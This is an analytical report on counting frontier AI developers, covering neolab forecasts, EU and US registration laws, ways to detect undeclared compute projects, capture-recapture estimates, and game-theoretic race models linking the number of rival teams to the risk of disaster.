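Most neolabs have no model that scores anywhere near the leaders', and several have not released one. FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* (2026) forecasts when six neolabs will first have a frontier model.

| Lab | 10 per cent chance by | Median | 90 per cent chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | November 2027 | April 2031 | July 2039 |
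| Reflection AI | June 2028 | October 2031 | Never |
| Thinking Machines Lab | July 2028 | January 2032 | June 2041 |
| Ineffable Intelligence | August 2029 | October 2036 | Never |
| Discovery Loop | June 2029 | January 2038 | Never |
| AMI Labs | September 2030 | June 2039 | Never |

"Never" in the last column means that the forecasters give the lab more than a 10 per cent chance of never producing a frontier model. For a lab that releases models, a frontier model is one in the top five of a recognised index. For a lab that does not, press reports and independent experts would have to establish credibly that its model was in that class. The second test applies to Safe Superintelligence, which has released nothing.

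The forecasters started with the evidence on each lab, such as its models, money and access to chips. They then pushed their forecast dates later to account for the difficulty of matching an established company's resources. FutureSearch reports that this added a few months for Safe Superintelligence and several years for Discovery Loop, which FutureSearch expects to use mainly other companies' models. The forecasters also considered the chance that a larger company would buy a lab and end its independent attempt.

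Safe Superintelligence has the earliest median partly because Nvidia invested $5 billion in it in July. That took its total funding to about $8 billion, compared with $3 billion in the earlier neolab lists. Thinking Machines has the highest forecast for computing power, with a median of 0.9 gigawatts at the end of 2028, about half of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

Taken at face value, the forecasts imply that about two of the six labs will have had a frontier model by early 2032. But the ranges are so wide that they rule out very little; the range for Safe Superintelligence covers nearly 12 years. None of the forecasts can be checked properly for some time.

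The top-five test may also give dates that are too late for anyone counting companies. FutureSearch compares Reflection AI's first model, which scored 30, with the 54 needed for fifth place in October. If two companies' models held all of the top five places, a neolab could rank third among companies and still fail the test.

FutureSearch's view of AI progress probably also affects the forecasts. It helped produce the AGI timelines behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI development, and has predicted superhuman AI around 2031. The article's author expects OpenAI or Anthropic to build superintelligence before any neolab has "anything serious". Someone who expected current methods to stall would give the neolabs better odds, especially those trying different ones. AMI Labs is building world models because its founder, Yann LeCun, does not think language models will lead to human-level AI.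 FutureSearch acknowledges that AMI Labs' success would barely show on a leaderboard for text models.

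## Official registers and the projects they miss

Developers decide what to publish and release, so most counts depend partly on their choices. Laws in Europe and the United States now require some developers to report to a government, which can fine them if they don't. These reports provide another way to count developers, but each law covers only those that meet its criteria.

### Models above the EU's threshold

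The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", or a risk of large-scale harm. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Under *Article 52*, a company has two weeks to notify the European Commission once its model passes that threshold or the company knows it will. The company can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate models itself, for instance after an alert from its scientific panel.

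The Commission must publish a list of these models and keep it up to date while protecting trade secrets. Anyone using the list to count competitors would need to group the models by developer, as with Epoch AI's list of models above the same threshold. The official list could become very long if Kumar and Manning's forecast is right. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to.

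A shorter list comes from the EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Kroet (2025) reported 26 early signatories in August 2025. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21, plus xAI, which had signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter applies only to the most advanced models, so many of the other signatories, such as the Italian telecoms company Fastweb, are not in the race.

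Only five of the 12 organisations on Epoch AI's list have signed any part of the code: Anthropic, Google, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. Meta, Nvidia and the three Chinese developers on the list (ByteDance, Huawei and Z.ai) have not. Yet the European Commission says that most of the relevant companies have signed. It may be leaving out companies that do not offer their large models in Europe, or it may know of models that Epoch AI does not.

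The Act also requires developers of general-purpose models, including less advanced ones, to publish a summary of their training data. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found 39 summaries and estimated that another 20 models should have had one. Only one summary came from a Chinese company, MiniMax. The researchers had to search by hand because some companies put theirs on obscure help pages. Google used one summary for a whole family of models, while Anthropic published separate ones, so the number of summaries is a poor guide even to the number of models.

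### Three American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses a higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations, including any further training after the original run. JD Supra's *California SB 53* explains that a company that exceeds the threshold is a "frontier developer", however well its model performs. If the company and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has more duties.

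Analysts disagree about how many companies California's SB 53 covers. *SB 53 FAQs*, a 2025 explainer on an earlier draft of the bill, counted two, OpenAI and xAI. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that only a few models had passed the compute threshold, including recent ones from the same two companies. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that the law covers five to eight companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

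Brookings also says that no current model meets the threshold, which would mean that no company qualifies because of a finished model. This claim is almost certainly wrong, because Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations and rates that estimate as fairly precise. Epoch AI's figures also differ from the other counts. The only other model on its list with an estimate above 10²⁶ is Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and it calls that estimate speculative. It puts OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵, below the threshold, and gives no figure for several other OpenAI models. In 2025, then, analysts disagreed about which companies California's law would cover and how many there were.

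New York's RAISE Act should settle part of this argument. It applies the same two thresholds to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. According to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), every large frontier developer must file a statement listing its names, offices and main owners, and a state office must publish a list of those that have filed. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that registration was open, with a deadline of 1 January 2027.

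The list will include only companies that file, and some that should file may not. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees. A year of daily penalties would come to less than a tenth of one per cent of the revenue at which a company counts as "large". A well-known company would probably still file, because operating without a statement is illegal and its rivals would notice its absence from the list.

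Illinois's SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed in July 2026, also takes effect on 1 January 2027. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* describes a similar test, with a compute threshold and the same $500 million in revenue, so the law should cover mostly the same companies. The main difference is that large developers must have annual independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

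These state registers may not last. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the US government wants a federal law that would override the states' rules.

The revenue test matters most for neolabs. *SB 53 FAQs* cites estimates that a training run at the threshold would cost in the high tens of millions of dollars. A lab that has raised $1 billion could afford several such runs, but investors' money is not revenue. A neolab with a huge model and no customers would have to report serious safety incidents in New York, but it would not appear on the state's list. For Google DeepMind and Musk's lab, by contrast, the parent companies' revenue counts towards the $500 million.

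### The French developer Mistral in each register

The choice of register can determine whether a company is counted. Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large 2, a model from the French company Mistral, was trained with 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold but well below the American ones.

| Register or list | Test | Mistral, judged by Large 2 |
|---|---|---|
| EU systemic-risk models | More than 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | In |
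| EU code of practice | Signature | In |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, plus $500 million in revenue for the fuller duties | Out |
| New York RAISE Act list | Both of the above, and activity in New York | Out |
| Illinois SB 315, large developers | Compute threshold and $500 million in revenue | Out |
| Seoul commitments | Signature | In |

Large 2 may actually fall below the European threshold. Epoch AI estimated its compute partly from benchmark scores, a method that was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch tested it. If the true figure were 2.2 times lower, it would be about 9.5 × 10²⁴, just under the European threshold. The model would remain under the American threshold even if the figure were 2.2 times higher. Mistral could enter the American registers by training a larger model, even if its position relative to its rivals stayed the same.

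### Voluntary lists

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish policies on how they would test for and limit severe risks from their models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that four more joined later, but only 12 companies had published such policies by December 2025. At least eight of the 20 had therefore not published one.

The Seoul list includes companies that few people would call leaders, such as Samsung and the South Korean internet company Naver. It also lacks some strong developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, although Z.ai did sign. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed separate commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance. Whether a company is on a voluntary list may depend more on who asked it to sign than on how capable its models are.

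The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, is more selective because it requires members to develop frontier models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The six members include Microsoft and Amazon, whose own labs are well behind the leaders, but not xAI.

Signing does not show how seriously a company takes its promise, either. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) rated xAI's safety framework as "substantially implemented" based on the company's own survey answers. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that some still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions.

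### What the registers leave out

A serious competitor, meaning one close enough to make the leaders change their pace, can still be outside every register. Moonshot is the clearest case. In July 2026, its best model was within three points of the leader on Artificial Analysis' index. Yet Moonshot has not signed the EU code, and it had no model on Epoch AI's list of those above 10²⁵ operations, though the list ends in mid-2025 and Moonshot may have passed the threshold since. The European duties apply to companies that offer models in the EU, and New York's apply only to models with a connection to the state, so a company that served only Chinese customers could ignore both.

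Laboratories that release nothing are even harder to count. Most American transparency duties begin when a company deploys a model, and Safe Superintelligence has not deployed one. The EU requires a company to notify the Commission earlier, while it is still developing a model that will pass the threshold. That could give officials advance notice of a new entrant if the entrant plans to sell in Europe.

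Officials may also know more than they publish about unreleased models at companies already on the registers. Every three months, large developers must send New York a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A state official could therefore learn that a company's best internal model is far ahead of its public one, while everyone else still ranks the company by its public model.

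Government projects are almost entirely outside these laws. The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for defence or national security. Government agencies have no sales, so they don't meet the revenue test in New York or Illinois. New York also exempts universities and Empire AI, a state-supported research computing consortium. All three states exclude lawful federal government activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

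### Evidence of state projects

There is good public evidence that the American and Chinese governments fund AI research and buy AI from companies, but much less evidence that either is building AGI itself on the scale of the leading companies.

In the United States, the case for a state project rests on a congressional advisory commission's call for a new Manhattan Project and on a few steps since. In November 2025, President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to begin the Genesis Mission, which is meant to use federal supercomputers and scientific data to train AI models and agents for research. The month before, the department's Argonne laboratory had announced plans for a machine with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Those chips would be equivalent to very roughly 250,000 H100s, about a seventh of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The stated purpose of both projects is scientific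 discovery.

The Pentagon's purchases are evidence against a rival military project. In July 2025, it awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A department with a better model of its own would have less reason to buy theirs. The four contracts are worth at most $800 million in total, less than 2 per cent of the $50 billion OpenAI planned to spend on computing power in 2026. Matching OpenAI's spending in secret would also be difficult. The main US intelligence budget was $76.5 billion in the 2024 financial year, so a $50 billion project would take about two thirds of it, unless the money came from the much larger defence budget.

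The Chinese government's 2017 AI plan set the goal of leading the world by 2030, and a state-backed laboratory founded in 2020 is called the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. Rendall and colleagues still doubt that China is racing. The supply of chips is stronger evidence because it does not depend on what leaders say. A secret project would have needed more chips to match OpenAI at the end of 2025 than all Chinese companies together are thought to have owned.

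None of this rules out a smaller classified project in either country. A government that decided to pursue AGI might also take control of an existing company instead of starting a new project, which would change who made the decisions without adding a competitor.

### Buildings, power and chips

A large AI project needs buildings, electricity and chips, so researchers can look for one that nobody has declared. Satellite images show construction, power lines and cooling equipment. An analyst can use the number and size of the cooling units to estimate how much heat a building gives off, and so how much power its chips use. Building permits often give floor area, and air-quality permits list generators. Contracts with electricity companies show how much power the operator expects a site to need. Chipmakers' accounts show roughly how many chips they sold, which limits how many an unknown buyer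 could have.

Permit records and aerial images are most useful together. In 2025, xAI had applied for permits for 15 gas turbines at its Memphis data centre, but environmental campaigners photographed 35 from the air, and thermal images showed that at least 33 were giving off heat. An analyst who relied only on the permit applications would have underestimated the power available to the site.

Whether researchers could find a small project depends mainly on how much power it uses. OpenAI has 1.9 gigawatts of power for 1.74 million H100-equivalents, or about 1.1 kilowatts each. The table applies that figure to projects of three sizes, on the same assumption as before that chips run at a third of their rated speed.

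| H100-equivalents | Power | Time to perform 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 11 megawatts | About 6 months |
| 100,000 | 110 megawatts | About 18 days |
| 1,000,000 | 1.1 gigawatts | Under 2 days |

Researchers would probably notice the largest of these, which would use as much electricity as roughly 870,000 American homes. They could see the middle one from above, but it would look like many commercial data centres. The smallest would not stand out, even though it could train a model above California's threshold in half a year. Researchers who rely on physical evidence can therefore find another company on OpenAI's scale but could easily miss a small team with an efficient method.

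Sales figures can also miss projects. A project with 100,000 H100-equivalents would have only 0.5 per cent of those sold by the end of 2025, far less than the uncertainty in any estimate of who owns them. In China, the same number would be about a tenth of the known stock. A project of that size would be easier to miss in sales records than in the country's total chip supply, because official sales exclude smuggled chips.

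Images of a building also cannot show who is using it or for what. Colossus 1 looked the same after SpaceX rented it to Anthropic. An analyst who finds an unexplained data centre still has to find out whether it is being used to train a general model, answer customers' questions or recommend videos. The analyst is more likely to learn this from staff, suppliers and company records. The EU's AI Office now has a channel for whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

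### Estimating how many projects are missing

Statisticians can use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many members of a group appear on no list. Ecologists developed it to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, then see how many of the next catch have marks. The method also works with two lists of names.

Suppose one researcher finds 20 AGI projects and another, working independently, finds 15, of which 10 are also on the first list. The second researcher found half of the first researcher's projects. If that researcher also found half of all the projects that exist, then 15 is half of the total, and the total is 30. In general:

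estimated total = (length of first list × length of second list) ÷ number of shared names

Here the estimated total is (20 × 15) ÷ 10 = 30 projects. The two lists together contain 25 different names, so about five projects are on neither.

The estimate is too low if one researcher copies from the other, because the copied names make that researcher's search look more thorough than it was. Suppose the second researcher adds five more names from the first list. The second list now has 20 names, 15 of them shared, and the estimate falls to (20 × 20) ÷ 15, or about 27. If the second researcher copies every name on the first list, the estimate falls to 25, which is the number of different names on the two lists, so no projects appear to be missing.

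Many lists of AI developers share the same errors because they use the same sources. If two researchers both rely on press reports, they will both find the famous projects and miss less publicised ones, even if they never see each other's work. Their lists will therefore overlap too much.

Lists with different rules cause the opposite error. Etzioni's 12 neolabs and IT Juzi's nine fast-growing start-ups have two names in common, which gives an estimate of 54. The overlap is small mainly because most of the start-ups on one list would not qualify for the other, so the estimate is meaningless.

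The EU code has 22 signatories, including xAI, and METR named 12 companies with published safety policies. Seven companies are on both lists, and that overlap suggests a total of about 38, compared with the 27 that the lists name. Companies that sign one voluntary document are probably more likely to publish another, which lowers the estimate. Many of the code's signatories have no advanced model and no reason to write such a safety policy, which raises it. Neither list includes any Chinese companies, so the two lists can't show how many Chinese developers they miss.

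Two lists based on unrelated evidence would work better, such as one of employers advertising for people to train general models and one of organisations using large amounts of computing power to train them. Secret projects would still be less likely than others to appear on either list, so an estimate based on the two would probably be too low.

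## How an extra team changes the risk in the first AI race model

Whether an unlisted project matters depends partly on how rivals affect one another's safety. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) published an early mathematical model of this in *Racing to the Precipice*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The report appeared in a journal in 2016, and economists such as Gan were still building on it ten years later.

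### The rules of the race

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability, c, which is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so

score = c − s

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers never finish, so their precautions have no effect on the outcome.

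A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

The maximum, µ, sets how much capability counts compared with caution. If µ is 0.6, the weakest possible team can beat the strongest by taking no precautions if the strongest takes them all. If µ is 5, dropping every precaution closes only a fifth of the gap between the weakest and the strongest.

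Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team would want to change on its own. They did this for teams that know everyone's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know nobody's, including their own.

### When every team knows everyone's capability

Suppose the leader has a capability of 0.5, the runner-up has 0.3, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the runner-up can overtake it with a safety level just under 0.4. The runner-up's payoff would then be almost 0.4 for winning, compared with 0.3 (half of 0.6) for losing, so it overtakes.

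To stay ahead, the leader has to take fewer precautions. If it lowers its safety level to 0.4, the runner-up can win only by going below 0.2. Winning that way would give the runner-up an expected payoff slightly below 0.2, while losing gives it exactly 0.2, so it stops trying to win. The leader then wins with a 60 per cent chance of disaster.

In general, the runner-up can win only if its safety level is below the leader's by more than the leader's lead in capability. The leader is secure once winning on those terms is no better for the runner-up than losing:

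s − lead = (1 − e) × s

which gives

s = lead ÷ e

up to a maximum of 1. A leader that is further ahead can afford to be more careful.

The average lead depends on the number of teams. If n teams have random capabilities between 0 and µ, they divide that range into n + 1 stretches with the same average length. The lead is the top stretch but one, between the two strongest teams, so its average length is µ ÷ (n + 1). As long as µ is no larger than e, no lead is big enough to reach the maximum safety level, and the average risk of disaster is:

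risk = 1 − µ ÷ (e × (n + 1))

With µ at 0.6 and enmity at 1, the risk is 80 per cent for two teams, 85 per cent for three, 90 per cent for five and about 95 per cent for ten, so each extra team adds less risk than the one before. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same formula by adding up the risk over every possible lead.

### Why the gap between the top two matters most

In this version of the model, the number of teams affects the risk only by changing the average lead. Two teams with a gap of 0.2 between them carry the same risk as twenty teams with a gap of 0.2 between the top two.

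If a sixth team joins a race of five, it is equally likely to take any of the six places. Two times in three it comes third or lower and changes nothing. One time in six it becomes the new leader, and on average its lead is as large as the one it replaces. One time in six it comes second and, on average, halves the lead. The whole increase in average risk comes from this last case.

Comparing the two leading teams is therefore more useful for judging this kind of risk than listing all the competitors. In June 2026, OpenAI had a narrow lead on Epoch AI's capability index. That lead would have been about twenty times as large without Anthropic, but removing SpaceXAI, in ninth place, would not have changed it. Nobody knows how to convert index points into the model's units, but the comparison shows which rival would affect the risk.

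Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge. By the same reasoning, a merger between the top two teams would help most, but a merger between two followers could raise the risk if it brought them closer to the leader.

Distant followers may be more dangerous when enmity is high. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race between states that unfolds over time. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower is weak, the follower doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. But when enmity is high, a wider gap raises the risk, according to a summary in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023). Presumably a follower that dreads losing has more reason to take risks.

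Lower enmity can offset the risk added by extra teams. With µ at 0.6, five teams with an enmity of 0.5 carry an 80 per cent risk, the same as two teams with an enmity of 1. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) studied one way to reduce enmity, in which developers promise to give a share of any enormous AI profits to good causes.

Suppose enmity starts at 1, an agreement requires the winner to give away half its winnings, and every team values donated money at 60 per cent of money it keeps. Winning safely is then worth 0.8, and a rival's safe victory is worth 0.3 instead of nothing. The difference is 0.5, or 62.5 per cent of the value of winning, so enmity is effectively 0.625. With µ still at 0.6, the risk with five teams falls from 90 to 84 per cent. The agreement lowers the risk only if every team signs it and trusts the winner to pay.

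### When teams know less

If teams don't know even their own capability, they all choose the same safety level:

s = µ ÷ (e × n)

up to a maximum of 1. Extra teams lower it because a team's precautions matter only if it wins. With more rivals, each team is less likely to win, so cutting precautions costs it less on average, while the benefit of a slightly higher score stays the same.

If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses:

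s = c ÷ (e × (n − 1) + 1)

again up to 1. Strong teams are careful because they will probably win anyway. Weak teams take more risks, and all but the very strongest become less careful as the number of rivals grows.

The table shows the risk of disaster when enmity is 1.

| What teams know | µ = 0.6, two teams | µ = 0.6, five teams | µ = 2, two teams | µ = 2, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 70% | 88% | 0% | 60% |
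| Their own capability | 80% | 90% | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 80% | 90% | 42% | 67% |

More teams mean more risk throughout this table, but there are two exceptions elsewhere. When teams know nothing, extra teams add no risk as long as µ is at least e × n. This follows from Armstrong and colleagues' formula, although they write that extra teams strictly increase the danger in this case. With an enmity of 0.5 and µ at 3, six teams would be completely safe, and a seventh would raise the risk to 14 per cent.

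The other, more surprising exception is that extra teams reduce the risk when teams know only their own capability and µ is high. With an enmity of 0.5 and µ at 3, the risk rises from 8 per cent with two teams to 17 per cent with five. With µ at 5, it falls from 3 per cent to about 1 per cent. In this condition, only weak teams take risks and the strongest team always wins. The strongest of five teams is unlikely to be weak, so the winner is unlikely to have taken risks.

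This is a weak argument for having more competitors. In that example, extra teams help only once the risk is down to about 5 per cent. The teams must also stay ignorant of one another's capabilities, which is difficult when anyone can test a rival's released models.

### Whether publishing rankings could do harm

In this model, teams that know nothing about where they stand are never in more danger than teams that know something. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to this state of ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be or which approach would work. Developers now have benchmarks that show them roughly where they stand, so they have probably lost some of that protection.

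Publishing a ranking shows every team the others' capability, where before each knew only its own. With five teams, an enmity of 0.5 and µ at 5, this raises the risk from about 1 per cent to 22 per cent. With the ranking, the race is dangerous whenever the top two teams are close in capability. This happens much more often than all the teams being weak, which makes the race dangerous without a ranking but is rare when µ is high.

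But the same information can reduce the risk. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and µ at 0.6, the risk falls from 73 to 60 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest that teams share more when enmity and µ are both low, and keep their knowledge private otherwise. They add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust needed for agreements.

The model is less useful for judging the effect of publishing a count, because it assumes that every team already knows how many rivals it has. But it does show how a wrong count could do harm. With an enmity of 1 and µ at 0.6, the risk is 70 per cent for two teams that know nobody's capability. If both believed there were five teams, they would choose the safety level for five, and the risk would rise to 88 per cent. Telling developers that they had 72 rivals, without mentioning that most were tiny, could make them less careful. If they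 knew everyone's capability, the wrong number would make no difference, because the leader would base its safety level only on its lead.

Later work weakens the case for secrecy. In the original model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small the margin. Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck to a race between two states, using a setting called decisiveness to control how much a better score improves a state's chances. With µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, secrecy about capabilities was safer only when decisiveness was above about 6. At that level, a state that outscores its rival by 0.1 wins about 65 per cent of the time.

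In less decisive races, information helped. States that learned they were far apart competed less, and states that learned they were close had less to gain from cutting precautions, because luck could still decide the winner. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be more decisive when the technology is a new version of an existing one, and less decisive when researchers have to search through many ideas. By that reasoning, rankings would be riskier among companies scaling up similar language models than among neolabs trying untested methods.

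They also give historical examples of both effects. The Soviet Union publicly launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, and the United States, which was close behind, prioritised its own delayed programme and launched a satellite four months later. In the missile race of the same period, Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal. The US Air Force believed the country was far behind, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, since the researchers chose them to fit. Still, the missile race shows the danger of inaccurate rankings.

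Openness can also help when rivals can respond to what they see. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled two firms and found that a firm has more reason to stop if its rival will notice and stop too. But faster detection can backfire at moderate levels of trust, because each firm may wait for the other to stop first. They also found, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new models until release, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival finds out.

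The leading companies probably learn little from public indices that they couldn't learn by testing one another's products. Information about unreleased models would matter more. The confidential reports that New York will require could inform officials without showing a company how close its rivals are. But they would do little to support the mutual restraint that Fudenberg and Koh describe, which depends on rivals seeing each other's progress.

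### Assumptions behind the percentages

The risks of 80 and 90 per cent follow from setting µ at 0.6. Nobody has measured µ for AI, so these figures are not forecasts, and the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. With µ at 5, an enmity of 1 and full information, the risk is 19 per cent for two teams and 39 per cent for five.

The model also assumes that there is only one winner and that only the winner can cause a disaster. Real developers release AI systems one after another, and a company in fifth place can still release a dangerous one. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions also affect the outcome, the risk rose because each side bore only part of the consequences of its own carelessness and so took less care. Under that assumption, a follower could add risk even if it never threatened the leader's position.

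In the model, each team's capability is fixed and independent of the others', so adding a team doesn't change how strong the others are. In practice, researchers who leave the leading team to start a strong rival reduce its lead by both weakening that team and strengthening its competition. Distillation also links a follower's capability to the leader's.

In the model, each team chooses its safety level once, so it cannot punish a reckless rival, return a favour or keep to an agreement. The model also leaves out laws, customers and reputations, so a careless team loses nothing unless it causes a disaster. A real company might be fined, be sued or lose business customers. These pressures would probably make teams more careful however many there were, but they might not remove the effect of adding another team.

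Few later models test what effect the number of teams has. Emery-Xu and colleagues model two states, and Fudenberg and Koh model two firms. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also has two players, though it acknowledges that a real race might include private companies and smaller states.

### Why one unsafe team can be enough

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models the race differently. A population of 100 teams races in small groups, and teams tend to copy whichever strategy has been earning more, rather than working out the best choice in advance. Some teams always take precautions, some never do, and others take them at first and continue only while everyone else in their group does too.

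A race has a fixed number of steps. Safe teams pay a cost at every step and move at speed 1. Unsafe teams pay nothing and move faster, for example at speed 1.5. Each step brings in revenue, and the first team to finish wins a large prize, which teams share if they tie. An unsafe team may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. It may also get caught and lose the revenue from that step.

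When the race is short and the prize is much larger than the revenue, the result depends on two thresholds. Teams do better on average if everyone is safe, as long as the chance of a setback is above

1 − 1 ÷ s

where s now stands for the speed of unsafe teams. This threshold is the same for any number of teams. But safe behaviour wins out over unsafe behaviour only if the chance of a setback is above

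1 − 1 ÷ (N × H × s)

where N is the number of teams in a race and H is 1 + ½ + ⅓ and so on up to 1/N. The table gives both thresholds for a speed of 1.5.

| Teams in a race | Safety is better for the group above | Safety wins out above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 78% |
| 3 | 33% | 88% |
| 5 | 33% | 94% |
| 10 | 33% | 98% |

Between the two thresholds, teams learn to be unsafe even though they would be better off if they were all safe. With five teams, this happens when the chance of a setback is between 33 and 94 per cent.

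The second threshold rises because safe teams share the prize only if nobody in their race is unsafe. A single unsafe team finishes first and, unless it has a setback, takes the whole prize. If each team had an independent 10 per cent chance of being unsafe, a two-team race would include an unsafe team 19 per cent of the time, and a five-team race 41 per cent of the time. Teams that start safely and then copy the others do no better, because they have lost the prize by the time they react.

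In a short race, the chance of getting caught doesn't affect either threshold, because one step's revenue is tiny compared with the prize. A law that shut down an unsafe developer or took away its prize would deter unsafe development much more than anything in the model.

In a long race, revenue matters more than the prize, and adding teams raises the level of risk at which precautions are better for the group. Suppose each step brings in revenue of 6 for the whole group, precautions cost each team 1, and unsafe teams never get caught. With two teams, precautions are better for the group if the chance of a setback is above 33 per cent, but with five it must be above 83 per cent. Each of the five pays the full cost of precautions but gets only a fifth of the revenue. This measure counts only the developers' earnings, and anyone who includes harm to the public would want precautions at a much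 lower level of risk.

In Han and colleagues' model, all teams have the same ability, so any of them can win by being reckless. This fairly describes companies that are almost level, but not the small projects in the 2020 survey, so N should leave those out. At a speed of 1.5, the threshold is 92 per cent with the four companies that were within six months of the frontier on Epoch AI's index in June 2026, and 97 per cent with the nine that were within a year. The choice between those two counts therefore makes little difference in this model.

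## Economic models of 2026 on rivals, speed and safety

Safety work takes money, chips and staff that a company could use to move faster. The 2016 race model reduced this trade-off to a single choice of how careful to be. More recent models describe how firms divide a limited budget.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that split scarce resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of "doom", a catastrophe that harms every firm. When a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, each firm spends a larger share of its resources on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom.

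Extra rivals also give a firm some reasons to hurry less, as Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita (2026) explained in a summary of an earlier version of *Existential Risk and the AGI Race*. A firm with many rivals has less to spend, and a little extra speed improves its chance of winning by less. But its own carelessness harms it only if it wins, which it probably won't. On balance, with more rivals, the industry as a whole moves faster and the winner has taken fewer precautions.

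### Racing at an expected loss

Above a critical number of firms, all of them race even though each expects to lose from AGI. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, that doom would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* has a starker version of this argument, in which a catastrophe harms every player equally no matter who deploys first. Its severity therefore doesn't affect when any player chooses to deploy.

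A simple example with invented numbers shows how there can be a critical number. AGI is worth 1 to the firm that builds it safely, and doom costs every firm 1. The probability of doom equals the share of its resources that the winner spent on speed. A firm's chance of finishing in any year is proportional to the amount it spends on speed, and firms discount the future at 5 per cent a year. If each of n firms spends a share q on speed, the arrival of AGI is worth this much to a firm on average:

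(1 − q) ÷ n − q

The table shows the risk of doom when no firm would gain by changing its own share. If firms spent everything on speed, they would produce AGI in an average of ten years with the small pool of resources and one year with the large pool.

| Firms | Risk of doom, small pool | Risk of doom, large pool | Value of AGI's arrival to each firm, small pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.7% | 11.6% | 0.59 |
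| 2 | 23.9% | 21.4% | 0.14 |
| 3 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 0 |
| 5 | 26.0% | 27.8% | −0.11 |
| 10 | 26.7% | 29.9% | −0.19 |

The critical number here is three. With five firms and the small pool, the firm that finishes first can expect 0.48 and each of the others −0.26. The average is negative, but every firm still wants to be first.

The critical number depends on how bad doom would be for the firms. In this example, it would be four if the harm to a firm were half the value of the prize, and just over two if the harm were ten times that value. Nobody has measured these values for real companies, so it is unclear whether the number of American developers in Epoch AI's data, five, is above or below the critical number.

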